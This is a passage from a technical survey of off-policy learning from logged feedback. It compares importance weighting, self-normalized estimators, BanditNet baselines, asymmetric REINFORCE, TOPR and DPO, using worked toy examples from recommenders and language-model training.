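where $\omega$ is any weight that depends on the whole response. Without a KL penalty, $A(y)=r(y)-b$. With one, $A(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-b$. The baseline $b$ may depend on the prompt but not on the response.

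The core of the argument fits in a single prompt. Give each response its own score and let the policy be the softmax of the scores. The update then changes the score of response $y$ in proportion to

$$\mu(y)\,\omega(y)\,A(y)-\pi(y)\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\omega(y')\,A(y'),$$

and the best policy is a resting point, or *stationary point*, if this is zero for every response. With a KL penalty, the formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ gives

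$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\beta\log Z\quad\text{for every }y,$$

so $A$ has the same value, $\beta\log Z-b$, for every response. If that value isn't zero, it cancels from the condition, and what remains is that $\mu\omega$ must be proportional to $\pi^*$. In other words, $\omega$ must be the full importance weight, up to a constant. If $b=\beta\log Z$, then $A$ is zero everywhere and any weights will do, including no weights at all. The quantity $\beta\log Z$ is the *optimal soft value*, the highest reward after the penalty that any policy can achieve on that prompt.

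Without a penalty, the best policy gives zero probability to all but the best responses, so the others must have zero weight unless their reward equals the baseline. The best responses must have weights proportional to $\pi^*/\mu$. Cao and colleagues prove the same result for text written token by token (their Proposition 1).

In the shop example, the best policy under the KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$, calculated earlier, has probabilities of 0.433 for the jacket, 0.096 for the boots and 0.471 for the scarf. The click rates minus the penalty terms are 0.2 + 0.014 for the jacket, 0.1 + 0.114 for the boots and 0.3 − 0.086 for the scarf, all equal to 0.214. With a baseline of 0.214, the update leaves the policy unchanged. With a baseline of zero and no importance weights, the next update would lower the scarf's score and raise the jacket's, pulling the policy back towards the old one.

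Proposition 1 states conditions that an update must meet to settle at the best policy, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that the update will reach it. The conditions also concern one particular optimum, and there may be several. With right-or-wrong rewards, TOPR meets the conditions at the optimal policy that copies the logging policy's mix of right answers, because its weights there have the required proportions. With graded rewards it would fail to meet them, since second-best responses with positive rewards keep a weight of 1.

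### The grouped-mean update

Calculating $Z$ would mean adding up over every possible response. But at the best policy, all the penalized rewards are equal to $\beta\log Z$, so their average is too. The program can therefore take $m$ logged responses to the same prompt, calculate each penalized reward $a_i=r_i-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and use the group's mean $\bar a$ as the baseline:

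$$\frac1{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^m(a_i-\bar a)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x).$$

Cao and colleagues call this the group-relative policy gradient. It resembles GRPO, but it omits the importance ratio and includes the KL penalty in the quantity being averaged.

Suppose a group has two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.1$. At the start, $\pi=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the factors $a_i-\bar a$ are 0.5 and −0.5. When the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 8, the penalized rewards differ by 0.2, and the factors are 0.1 and −0.1. The update stops at a gap of 10, whereas DPO on a single pair has no such stopping point.

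This update also performs gradient descent on the variance of the penalized rewards within each group, since the gradient of that variance is the expression above times $-2\beta$. The variance is half the average squared difference in penalized reward between pairs of responses, so the method is closely related to the squared-loss version of DPO that stayed stable in the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues. Unlike that version, it uses the size of the gap between two rewards as well as their order.

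Nothing here requires knowing $\mu$, but the log has to contain the right responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the log contains only two of them. The variance is zero as soon as the ratio between those two is right, even if the policy gives 90% of its probability to the third. Cao and colleagues therefore assume *all-policy coverage*, which means that the log covers every policy training could produce. (A constant shift of the baseline, as in asymmetric REINFORCE, reduces this to covering one good policy.) They add up, over token positions $h$, the χ²-divergence between what a policy would have written so far and what the log contains. If the sum is at most $C$ for every policy in a finite class $\Pi$ that includes $\pi^*$, then with probability at least $1-\zeta$ the policy with the least variance falls short of the best penalized value by at most a constant times

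$$(H+B)\sqrt{\frac{(1+C)\log(|\Pi|/\zeta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts, $H$ the number of tokens and $B$ a limit on the size of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

This guarantee is also weak for long texts. At the last token, "what a policy would have written so far" is the entire response, so $C$ is at least as large as the variance of the full sequence weight. The update never calculates that weight, but its guarantee still depends on the variance being moderate for every policy in the class.

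The practical results are better than the bound suggests. Ritter and colleagues use a similar update in which the policy that wrote the responses is also the reference. They estimate the soft value as $\beta\log\frac1m\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}$ and fit $\beta\log(\pi/\mu)$ to the reward minus this value by least squares. If one of four solutions is right and $\beta=0.1$, the estimated value is 0.861. The right solution's target is then 0.139. Meeting the targets would make the right solution four times as likely and each wrong one over 5,000 times less likely.

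Ritter and colleagues synchronized their 4-billion-parameter model with the policy generating the solutions only once every 50 steps, yet it was more accurate on three maths competitions than GRPO with importance weights on data at most one step old. On programming problems, their method matched DeepCoder, a model trained with GRPO, using about 200,000 generated solutions instead of 650,000, at a lag of around 400 updates. However, they used a much smaller value of $\beta$ in the regression than in the baseline, so their baseline was not the soft value that Proposition 1 requires. The method evidently tolerates an inexact baseline, and its success supports the theory only indirectly.

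The fixed reference also matters. Yao and colleagues derive ordinary group-relative REINFORCE, which uses $r_i-\bar r$, from the same KL-penalized objective, but their reference moves to the current policy at every step, so the penalty is always zero at the moment of the update. They warn that this can converge to a poor policy. Suppose the shop had shown the jacket 70% of the time, the boots 28% and the scarf 2%. The average click rate is 0.174. Before multiplying by the step size, each update raises the jacket's score by 0.7 × 0.026 = 0.018 and the scarf's by only 0.02 × 0.126 = 0.0025. These increases never change, so the shop ends up always showing the jacket. With the old policy as a fixed reference and $\beta=0.02$, the update's resting point is a policy that shows the scarf 81% of the time.

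### Which update suits which system

A recommender that makes one choice at a time has a single ratio per row, so capped importance weights are a natural default. The KL-based update would also be valid, but its grouped mean needs several logged outcomes for the same context, and a user rarely arrives twice with the same history. A learned model could predict the baseline instead, but this adds another model that may be wrong. Chen and colleagues also object to methods that keep the new policy near the old one, because catalogues and tastes change too quickly.

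The KL-based update loses its justification in a recommender that plans whole sessions. The argument for it requires *deterministic transitions*, meaning that the current situation and the chosen action fully determine the next situation. Listeners are less predictable and may skip a track one day and love it the next. At the best policy, the penalized rewards are then equal only on average over this randomness, not along every logged session, so the update generally does not stay at the best policy. Short products of ratios with a low cap are easier to defend, although dropping ratios also introduces bias.

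A language model writing a single reply meets the requirement exactly, because the next situation is the text so far plus the new token. Long replies also make full importance weights useless, and a developer can easily collect several responses to each prompt. The grouped-mean update with a fixed reference therefore fits this case well if the log contains good responses and every response has a numerical reward. If the log contains preference pairs instead, the developer needs to either train a reward model first or use a DPO-type loss.

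If the responses are only a few updates old, capped token ratios are simpler and work about as well. TOPR is attractive when answers are either right or wrong and the developer wants the model to move far from its starting point. The KL-based update has no better guarantee for a model that searches the web or talks with a user between its messages than it does in a music session, because the replies the model receives are as unpredictable as a listener's mood.

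## Setting the baseline, and how propensity overfitting returns

Nearly all of these updates subtract a baseline from the reward. When a policy trains on its own fresh samples, the baseline affects only how noisy the updates are, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. When a policy trains on a fixed log, the baseline can change which policy scores highest. Recommender researchers described this as a flaw of IPS in 2015, and it returned in another form when language-model developers dropped the importance weights.

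### Propensity overfitting in a four-row log

Suppose a log has four rows, each from a different context. Every context has ten possible items and the logging policy chose among them uniformly, so every propensity is 0.1. The logged rewards are 1, 1, 2 and 2, and no item can earn more than 2. A flexible policy can treat each context separately. The table gives the IPS estimates for four such policies, with the rewards as logged and after subtracting 2.5 from each:

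| Policy | IPS | IPS after subtracting 2.5 | Average weight | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat every logged item | 15 | −10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| repeat the two items worth 2, avoid the other two | 10 | −2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| choose at random, as in the log | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| avoid every logged item | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

With the original rewards, the policy that is certain to repeat every logged item, including the two poor ones, scores highest. Its estimate of 15 is impossible, since no reward exceeds 2. After the subtraction, the policy that avoids every logged item, including the two good ones, scores highest, with 0. In both cases, which policy scores highest depends more on which items the old system happened to sample than on the rewards those items received.

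Swaminathan and Joachims named this *propensity overfitting*. Let $\hat S$ be the average importance weight in the log. Subtracting $b$ from every reward changes the IPS estimate by exactly $-b\hat S$:

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,(r_i-b)=\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi)-b\,\hat S(\pi),\qquad \hat S(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_i w_i.$$

The subtraction lowers all estimates equally on average, because $\hat S$ averages 1 for every policy over many possible logs. But in any one log $\hat S$ differs between policies, so a learner can raise its score by increasing $\hat S$ when rewards are positive or decreasing it when they are negative.

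Swaminathan and Joachims show in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that the error has no fixed limit. Their example has $k$ contexts and $k$ outputs, and the best policy is worth 2. If every context in the log is different, an overfitted policy has an estimated value of at least $k$.

CRM's variance penalty only partly prevents propensity overfitting. In the four-row log, the estimate of 15 has a standard error of about 2.9, so $\lambda$ would have to be at least 4.5 to bring the score down to 2. With negative rewards the penalty doesn't help at all, because the policy that avoids the logged actions has an estimated variance of zero.

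### Self-normalization

The self-normalized estimator (SNIPS) divides the IPS estimate by the average weight:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SNIPS}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The result is a weighted average of the logged rewards, so it always stays within their range. Subtracting 2.5 from every reward lowers the estimate by exactly 2.5 for every policy. In the four-row log, repeating everything now scores 1.5 instead of 15. SNIPS is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the estimate often has lower variance than IPS.

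Swaminathan and Joachims put SNIPS into POEM in place of IPS and called the result Norm-POEM. They repeated the multi-label experiments, once with all rewards shifted to be positive and once with all of them negative. The results for two of the four datasets, averaged over ten runs, were as follows:

| Method | TMC: average weight | TMC: wrong labels | LYRL: average weight | LYRL: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
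| POEM, positive rewards | 2.802 | 2.152 | 1.230 | 0.914 |
| POEM, negative rewards | 0.000 | 17.305 | 0.175 | 2.399 |
| Norm-POEM, positive rewards | 0.938 | 2.072 | 0.945 | 0.799 |
| Norm-POEM, negative rewards | 0.941 | 2.079 | 0.945 | 0.799 |

Tossing a coin for each label would get an average of 11 of the 22 labels wrong on TMC and 2 of the 4 wrong on LYRL. POEM with negative rewards did worse than that on both. Its good results therefore depended on the sign of the rewards, a convention unrelated to the task. Norm-POEM was almost unaffected by the shift, and it beat POEM on all four datasets even when POEM had the favourable sign. It also trained faster, taking 228 seconds on TMC compared with POEM's 717, because POEM's parameters kept growing as training pushed the probability of every logged output towards 1.

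The variance penalty is still necessary. Without it, SNIPS made 3.609 errors per example on TMC, slightly more than the logging policy's 3.442.

The average weight is also a useful warning sign by itself. In the four-row log it is 10 for the policy that repeats everything, when it should be 1. A more common check is *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends it as a guard against propensity overfitting and rejects any estimate for which it falls below 1% of the number of rows. But this check would not detect the overfitting here, because it measures how unequal the weights are, not whether they are all too large. All four weights equal 10, so the effective sample size is 1600/400 = 4, the maximum possible.

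SNIPS has its own weakness when the target policy can choose outputs that the logging policy never would. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a recommender with continuous actions, where the logging policy samples uniformly within fixed borders. A learned policy can move most of its probability outside those borders. The expected weight then falls below 1, which the paper warns can inflate the SNIPS estimate. Shrinking all the weights equally would not change the estimate, so the increase must come from keeping a little probability where the logged rewards were highest. The policy's estimated value then reflects those rewards, even though the policy rarely chooses the actions that earned them.

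One can also keep IPS and correct it with a baseline $b$, using the estimate $b+\frac1n\sum_i w_i(r_i-b)$, which is unbiased for any $b$ fixed in advance. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) claims that such additive corrections are better than SNIPS for evaluating policies. When learning a policy, however, the $b$ outside the sum does not change which policy scores highest, and subtracting $b$ inside the sum can still lead to propensity overfitting.

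### BanditNet's search over baselines

SNIPS doesn't suit large networks, which train on small batches of rows, because its denominator depends on the whole log. *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke, 2018) presents BanditNet, which avoids this problem by turning self-normalization into a search over baselines.

Suppose we knew the average weight $S^*$ of the policy with the best SNIPS estimate. We could then maximize the ordinary IPS estimate among policies with $\hat S=S^*$, since dividing by a constant doesn't change the winner. The standard way to impose such a constraint is to subtract a multiple of the constrained quantity from the objective, which gives

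$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi)-b\,\hat S(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,(r_i-b).$$

The multiplier $b$ is a baseline, and the sum now splits into one term per row. Nobody knows $S^*$, so BanditNet trains a network for each of several baselines and keeps the network with the best SNIPS estimate on the log.

Raising the baseline lowers the average weight of the resulting policy. To see why, let $\pi_1$ be the best policy at baseline $b_1$ and $\pi_2$ the best at a higher baseline $b_2$. Each scores at least as well as the other on its own objective. Adding the two inequalities gives $(b_2-b_1)(\hat S(\pi_1)-\hat S(\pi_2))\ge0$. (The paper states this for losses, which reverses the direction.)

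Joachims and colleagues tested BanditNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. A hand-written logging policy guessed a category for each picture and was wrong about 49% of the time. The log recorded the guess, its propensity and whether it was right. The test error of a standard image network trained on this log fell from 13% to 8.2% as the number of logged guesses grew. With enough guesses, the network matched the same network trained on the correct labels.

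With a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, baselines between 0 and 0.2 worked well. A baseline of 1, which is plain IPS applied to losses, gave a policy worse than the logging policy. The current policy's expected reward, a common baseline in reinforcement learning, would be about 0.9 here and also did badly.

That last failure is surprising, because calculus gives exactly this value for the baseline. Where the ratio $\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}/\hat S$ is largest, its gradient is zero, so $\nabla\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}=b\,\nabla\hat S$ with $b$ equal to the ratio. The baseline that reproduces the best SNIPS policy is therefore that policy's own estimated value. At this baseline, however, the policy scores $\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}-b\hat S=0$, as does a policy that avoids the whole log. Lower baselines break the tie in favour of repeating right guesses, which is probably why they worked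 better.

Searching over baselines doesn't help when the policy is too flexible. In the four-row log, with any baseline below 1, the policy learns to repeat everything, and its average weight is 10. With a baseline between 1 and 2, it repeats only the two better items, and its average weight is 5. With a higher baseline, it avoids the logged items. No baseline makes a policy with an average weight of 1 the only best solution. Joachims and colleagues advise discarding solutions whose average weight is too far from 1. In their experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the average weight was within 0.974 to 1.026, and they treat anything outside it as suspicious.

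They prove that, for a policy fixed in advance, the probability that the average weight differs from 1 by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2p^2}$, where $p$ is the smallest propensity. With 50,000 rows and propensities of at least 0.1, the probability of a difference above 0.1 is less than 1 in 10,000. For a long text with a propensity of $10^{-60}$, the bound guarantees nothing. An average far from 1 is normal in that case even without overfitting, so the alarm is of little use for whole responses.

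### Machine translation, an early language case

The problem arose for text in machine translation well before it did in chatbots. In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) prove two theorems about learning from logged translations with rewards between 0 and 1.

If every logged translation has a positive reward, the IPS estimate is largest when the policy gives each one a probability of 1. This is because each row contributes $r\pi/\mu$, which grows with $\pi$ for any positive $r$. The same holds for a deterministic log, where the estimator treats every propensity as 1.

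The second theorem is that the self-normalized estimate reaches its maximum when the policy gives some probability to at least one translation with the highest logged reward and none to any logged translation with a lower reward, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. In the four-row log, a policy could give a probability of 0.001 to the item worth 2 in the third context and zero to the other logged items. Its SNIPS estimate would be the maximum of 2, with an average weight of 0.0025. Translations that scored just below the maximum lose all their probability, and nothing controls where that probability goes, so it may go to translations worse than the logged ones.

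Stopping training early limits the damage. The better solution is to use a reward predictor that also scores translations outside the log, as in doubly robust estimation. Training then moves probability towards translations with high predicted rewards, whether or not they are in the log.

The experiments are in a companion paper by Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*. They trained a German–English system mostly on parliamentary debates, web pages and news, and then had it translate the sentences of TED talks. The log kept only the most probable translation of each sentence. The reward was the translation's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human reference translation. A second task moved a French–English system from parliamentary debates to news. The table shows the test results in BLEU points:

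| | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| starting system | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| self-normalized | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| with reward predictor | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| with rescaled reward predictor | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| system tuned on the references | 25.58 | 28.08 |

The last method multiplies the predicted rewards by a factor chosen to minimize variance. On the TED talks, it closed more than two thirds of the gap to the system tuned on references.

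Randomly sampled logs gave similar gains, so the authors conclude that deterministic logging is acceptable. They suggest that the variety of the sentences makes up for the missing randomness, because the same phrase appears in many contexts and the old system translated it in different ways. This seems plausible for a model that scores short phrases, but it depends on the model generalizing correctly across sentences. The rewards were also simulated from reference translations, so they were much more consistent than user feedback.

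The estimators worked better for improving a system than for measuring its quality. On 10,000 sampled TED translations, they overestimated the tuned system's BLEU by 4 to 8 points, more than the difference in BLEU between that system and the starting one.

### Baselines without importance weights

Current language-model methods often leave out the importance weights, and this changes what a baseline does. With exact weights, its expected contribution to the gradient is $-b\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\nabla\log\pi]=-b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0$, because probabilities always add up to 1. Propensity overfitting is then an accident of finite samples. Without weights, the contribution is

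$$-b\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\nabla\log\pi]=b\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi),$$

which doesn't vanish even with unlimited data. A positive baseline pushes the policy away from the logged responses, and a negative one pulls it towards them, whatever rewards they earned.

Le Roux and colleagues prove the full version as Proposition 3.1 in their paper on TOPR. Unweighted REINFORCE on a log minimizes

$$\text{constant}+R^+\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^+\|\pi)-R^-\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^-\|\pi)-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi).$$

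Here $\mu^+$ is the distribution of logged responses with positive rewards, weighted by reward, and $R^+$ is their total reward. $\mu^-$ and $R^-$ are defined the same way for negative rewards. The policy imitates successes, moves away from failures, and moves towards or away from the log as a whole depending on the sign of $b$. The divergences run from the log to the policy, the opposite direction to the usual KL penalty, so they become infinite if the policy gives a logged response zero probability.

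This closely resembles the four-row log. Large positive rewards lead to copying the log, and large negative ones lead to avoiding it. But self-normalization can't help here, because there are no weights to normalize.

### Asymmetric REINFORCE

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) ask which baseline is best for this unweighted update. They use plain REINFORCE on logged data with a deliberately low baseline. They argue that a model can learn from its own failures but learns less from another policy's, since it might never have made those mistakes.

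Their main theorem assumes a separate adjustable score for each response. Let $V^\mu$ be the logging policy's average reward. If $b<V^\mu$, training converges to

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\big(\mu(y)\,(r(y)-b)-\tau\big)^+}{V^\mu-b},$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero and $\tau$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The closer $b$ comes to $V^\mu$, the fewer responses survive. At $b=V^\mu$ usually only one does, the response with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-b)$, which need not be the best.

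Consider again the shop that showed the jacket 70% of the time, the boots 28% and the scarf 2%, with click rates of 20%, 10% and 30% and an average of 0.174. It trains to convergence, logs a new round of data with the resulting policy, and trains again with the same baseline:

| Baseline | Jacket, boots, scarf after one round | Scarf after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80%, 16%, 3% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 95%, 0%, 5% | 97% |
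| 0.17 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| 0.174 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0% |

At a baseline of 0.1, the scarf's advantage over the baseline is twice the jacket's, so the odds of choosing it over the jacket double every round. At 0.17, the first round eliminates the scarf, and it cannot return in later rounds. Arnal and colleagues prove that every round improves the average reward if the baseline is below $V^\mu$, but that repeated rounds reach the best response only if the baseline is below some lower threshold. A very low baseline meets both conditions, but the policy then improves slowly.

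A simulation with 100 actions and an average reward of about 0.54 ran for 40 rounds of 500 steps each. Baselines of 0.5 or less produced better final policies than baselines of 0.525 or 0.54, and training got stuck after the first round when the baseline was at or above the average reward.

They then trained two language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion, on the MATH problems. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The model wrote eight solutions per problem, and the copy that wrote them was updated only once every 250 steps. The baseline was the average reward of the eight solutions plus a constant shift. With a shift of zero, all seven Llama runs collapsed, while a shift of −0.1 kept training stable. Positive shifts caused collapse sooner. As long as the shift was negative, accuracy tended to rise as it approached zero, so the best setting is close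 to the cliff edge. (*Don't Let Gains FADE*, a 2026 paper on weighting successes and failures, gives the recommended shift as 0.01, but the original recommendation is about −0.1.)

The theorem doesn't fully explain the collapse. With separate scores, a policy that concentrates on one response per prompt can still earn a good reward. But a language model shares its parameters between prompts, and losing variety on the training problems seems to damage its answers to other problems. *ASymPO* (2026) points to another cause. Subtracting the group's average makes the adjustments add up to zero, but the loss multiplies each one by the response's negative log-probability. If the adjustments are 0.5 for a good response and −0.5 for a bad one, and their average negative log-probabilities per token are 0.4 and 2, they contribute 0.2 and 1 to the size of the loss, so the bad response dominates.

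Independent evidence for the lower baseline is mixed. In Lei and colleagues' test on stale solutions, asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% over seven sets of maths problems, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. Asymmetric REINFORCE did much better on MATH and GSM8K but worse on all three sets from the AMC and AIME competitions.

### Favouring failures or successes

TOPR seems to contradict all this, because it works best with a baseline that favours failures. Le Roux and colleagues describe a baseline by the *effective proportion* of positive examples. If a fraction $p$ of the logged answers is right, with rewards of 1 and −1, this is the share of the total weight that falls on right answers:

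$$\tilde p=\frac{p\,(1-b)}{p\,(1-b)+(1-p)\,(1+b)}$$

Setting $b$ to the average reward, $2p-1$, always gives correct answers exactly 50% of the total absolute weight. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same balance for rewards of 0 and 1. Asymmetric REINFORCE sets the baseline 0.1 below the average, which raises the share to 55% when half the answers are right and to 64% when only one in eight is.

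Le Roux and colleagues trained TOPR on two sets of 50,000 GSM8K solutions, one with 10% correct answers and the other with 50%, and varied the baseline. With both sets, accuracy peaked when the effective proportion of correct answers was 10–20% and fell markedly when it exceeded 50%. Accuracy on MATH peaked in the same range. When half the answers are correct, an effective proportion of 15% requires a baseline of 0.7, far above the average reward of zero.

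The most likely explanation is that TOPR reduces the weight on wrong answers as they become less likely, while asymmetric REINFORCE keeps it fixed until the next batch of solutions arrives. At a baseline of 0.7, TOPR starts with a weight of 0.3 on each right answer and 1.7 on each wrong one, but it multiplies the weight of a wrong answer by its importance weight, capped at 1. Once wrong answers are a tenth as likely as when the model wrote them, their weight is 0.17. For one right and one wrong answer, the right answer's share of the total weight has then risen from 15% to 64%. Asymmetric REINFORCE doesn't make this adjustment, so it needs a smaller weight on wrong answers from the start.

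TOPR uses the same baseline for every problem, so the baseline also affects how much each problem counts in training. If an easy problem has 15 right answers out of 16 and a hard one has only 1, training on right answers alone would count the easy problem 15 times as much. At a baseline of 0.7, the total weights are 6.2 for the easy problem and 25.8 for the hard one, so the hard problem counts about four times as much. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that this emphasis on hard problems helps the model generalize. Asymmetric REINFORCE measures each answer against the average for its own problem, which already gives these two problems equal weight before the shift. Part of TOPR's gain from a high baseline may therefore come from giving hard problems more weight rather than from learning more from failures.

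Fading weights can't be the full explanation, though, because BanditNet also multiplies failures by an importance weight, and it did best with baselines that strongly favoured successes. This may be because a right guess in CIFAR-10 identifies the category, while a wrong one rules out only one of ten. A language model that already solves many problems may only need to stop repeating certain mistakes. An experiment that varied both the baseline and the weights on failures would show how much each contributes.

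The effective proportion also doesn't show that asymmetric REINFORCE can train the model to imitate wrong answers. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, their average reward is −1 and the shifted baseline is −1.1, so each answer gets a weight of +0.1.

### A lowered baseline as pessimism

Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\nabla\log\pi]$ to the update, which is ordinary training to imitate the log. Yao and colleagues derive the same term and describe it as regularization towards an older policy's responses. Cao and colleagues prove that this term protects against responses the log doesn't contain.

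Their proof concerns the grouped-mean update with a KL penalty. That update fixes only the ratios between logged responses, so it can't rule out a policy that puts most of its probability on an unlogged response. The imitation term penalizes such a policy. If the log contains two equally good responses, their average negative log-probability is 0.69 under a policy that gives each 50% and 3.0 under one that gives each 5%, so the lowered baseline favours the first policy.

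Cao and colleagues show that, under some conditions, minimizing the combined objective is equivalent to a game. For each policy, an opponent picks the reward model that rates it lowest while still fitting the log reasonably well, and the learner picks the policy that does best against this opponent. An unlogged response then can't look good merely because nobody has rated it. The learner is pessimistic in the technical sense that it judges each policy by a low estimate of its value that is still consistent with the data.

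The result is a weaker requirement on the data. The guarantee for the plain grouped-mean update needs the log to cover every policy that training could produce. With the lowered baseline, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ competes with any comparison policy $\pi$ that the log covers well. With probability at least $1-\zeta$,

$$J_\beta(\pi)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\chi^2_h(\pi\,\|\,\mu)+(H+B)^2\log\frac{N}{\zeta}\right),$$

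where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor and $\chi^2_h$ compares what $\pi$ and the logging policy would have written up to token $h$. $N$ measures the size of the policy class, and $H$ and $B$ are again the length of the response and the limit on $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Only the comparison policy's divergence appears, so badly covered policies elsewhere in the class do no harm. For long texts even this one divergence can be enormous, unless the comparison policy stays close to the log.

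The theorem does not cover the method that Arnal and colleagues tested, which had no KL penalty. It also requires a much smaller shift, $\delta=(m-1)/(2m\sqrt n)$ for $n$ prompts with $m$ responses each. With 10,000 prompts and eight responses each, that is about 0.004 instead of 0.1. The shift has to shrink as the data grow because any shift moves the update's resting point away from the best policy. The proof also assumes that the policy class contains a suitable blend of any two of its members, which is hard to verify for a neural network.

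### Why DPO ignores constant shifts

DPO needs no baseline, because Bradley–Terry preferences depend only on reward differences. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes neither the annotators' choices nor the loss, so DPO can't undergo the reversal that made POEM fail when the rewards changed sign.

However, the loss depends on the trained model only through the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so their total probability can fall without increasing the loss. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1. Training could raise the first to 0.8 and lower the second to 0.04, or lower them to 0.002 and 0.0001. The ratio is 20 in both cases, so at $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. In the second case, more than 99% of the probability is on responses that no annotator compared.

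Le Roux and colleagues note that the DPO objective can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It resembles the policy that avoids the four-row log, except that DPO still ranks the logged responses correctly. In SNIPS, a collapsing average weight would reveal the problem, but the DPO loss contains no such quantity, so a developer has to track the probabilities of both responses separately.

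## Detecting probability that moves to outputs nobody rated

Probabilities add up to 1, so if training makes the logged responses less likely, other responses must become more likely. The log contains no feedback on those other responses, and which of them gain depends on how the model generalizes. For example, a shop's network trained on clicks on scarves may start recommending gloves because it represents the two similarly, but the log doesn't show whether this is a good idea. Recommender researchers have studied the clearest case, in which the old system could never have shown an item.

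### Items the old system never showed

A log has *deficient support* if the logging policy gives zero probability to outputs that the target policy may choose. IPS then leaves the rewards of those outputs out of its sum. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the resulting bias as

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\in U(x)}\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\Big],$$

where $U(x)$ is the set of unsupported outputs. A variance penalty does not reduce this bias.

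Leaving an output out of the log has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. This counts against the output if the other rewards are positive and favors it if they are negative. Suppose the invented shop never shows the scarf, and users click on the jacket 20% of the time. If a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, always showing the jacket scores 0.2 and always showing the scarf scores 0, so the shop keeps the jacket. If a click counts as 0 and no click as −1, the jacket scores −0.8 and the scarf still scores 0, which is now the best possible score. The shop learns to show only the scarf, even if nobody would click on it. Propensity overfitting also depends on the sign of the rewards, but it results from chance in a finite log, whereas this failure would occur even with an infinite log.

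Sachdeva and colleagues measure the danger by the *support divergence* $D(\pi)$, the average probability that a policy gives to unsupported outputs. They prove that for some rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, IPS can choose a policy that falls short of the best one by

$$(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\max_{\pi}D(\pi),$$

even with unlimited data. A single policy with a large divergence is enough to cause trouble. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1, and a bad one is worth −0.7 but puts 60% of its probability on unsupported outputs. IPS can miss up to 0.6 of the bad policy's losses, which makes the two policies look equally good.

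### Restricting actions, extrapolating rewards, restricting policies

The most direct remedy is to forbid unsupported outputs and rescale the other probabilities. This removes the bias, but the new policy can then never choose an item that the old one ruled out in that context, even if similar users loved it. It also takes a lot of computation, because the shop has to run the old policy for every visitor to find out which items to exclude, and after several rounds of retraining it has to run all the earlier policies too.

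Alternatively, the learner can fill in a predicted reward $\hat r$ for each unsupported output:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[w_i r_i+\sum_{y\in U(x_i)}\pi(y\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,y)\Big]$$

The prediction can be the lowest possible reward, which is cautious on any scale, or come from a click model. Doubly robust estimation fills in the click model's predictions automatically. But no logged row can correct a wrong prediction for an unsupported output, so in that case correct propensities no longer make up for a bad click model.

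The remedy that Sachdeva and colleagues prefer is to consider only policies whose support divergence stays below a limit. They estimate the divergence from the average importance weight $\hat S$, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat S(\pi)]=1-D(\pi).$$

If the target policy would show the scarf half the time and the shop never did, the weights average 0.5 instead of 1. Imposing the limit with a multiplier is equivalent to subtracting a baseline from every reward, as BanditNet does. The search over baselines that reduces propensity overfitting therefore also limits how much probability goes to unsupported items. However, the two problems can mask each other in $\hat S$, because overfitting to the logged items raises it and can cancel the drop caused by missing support.

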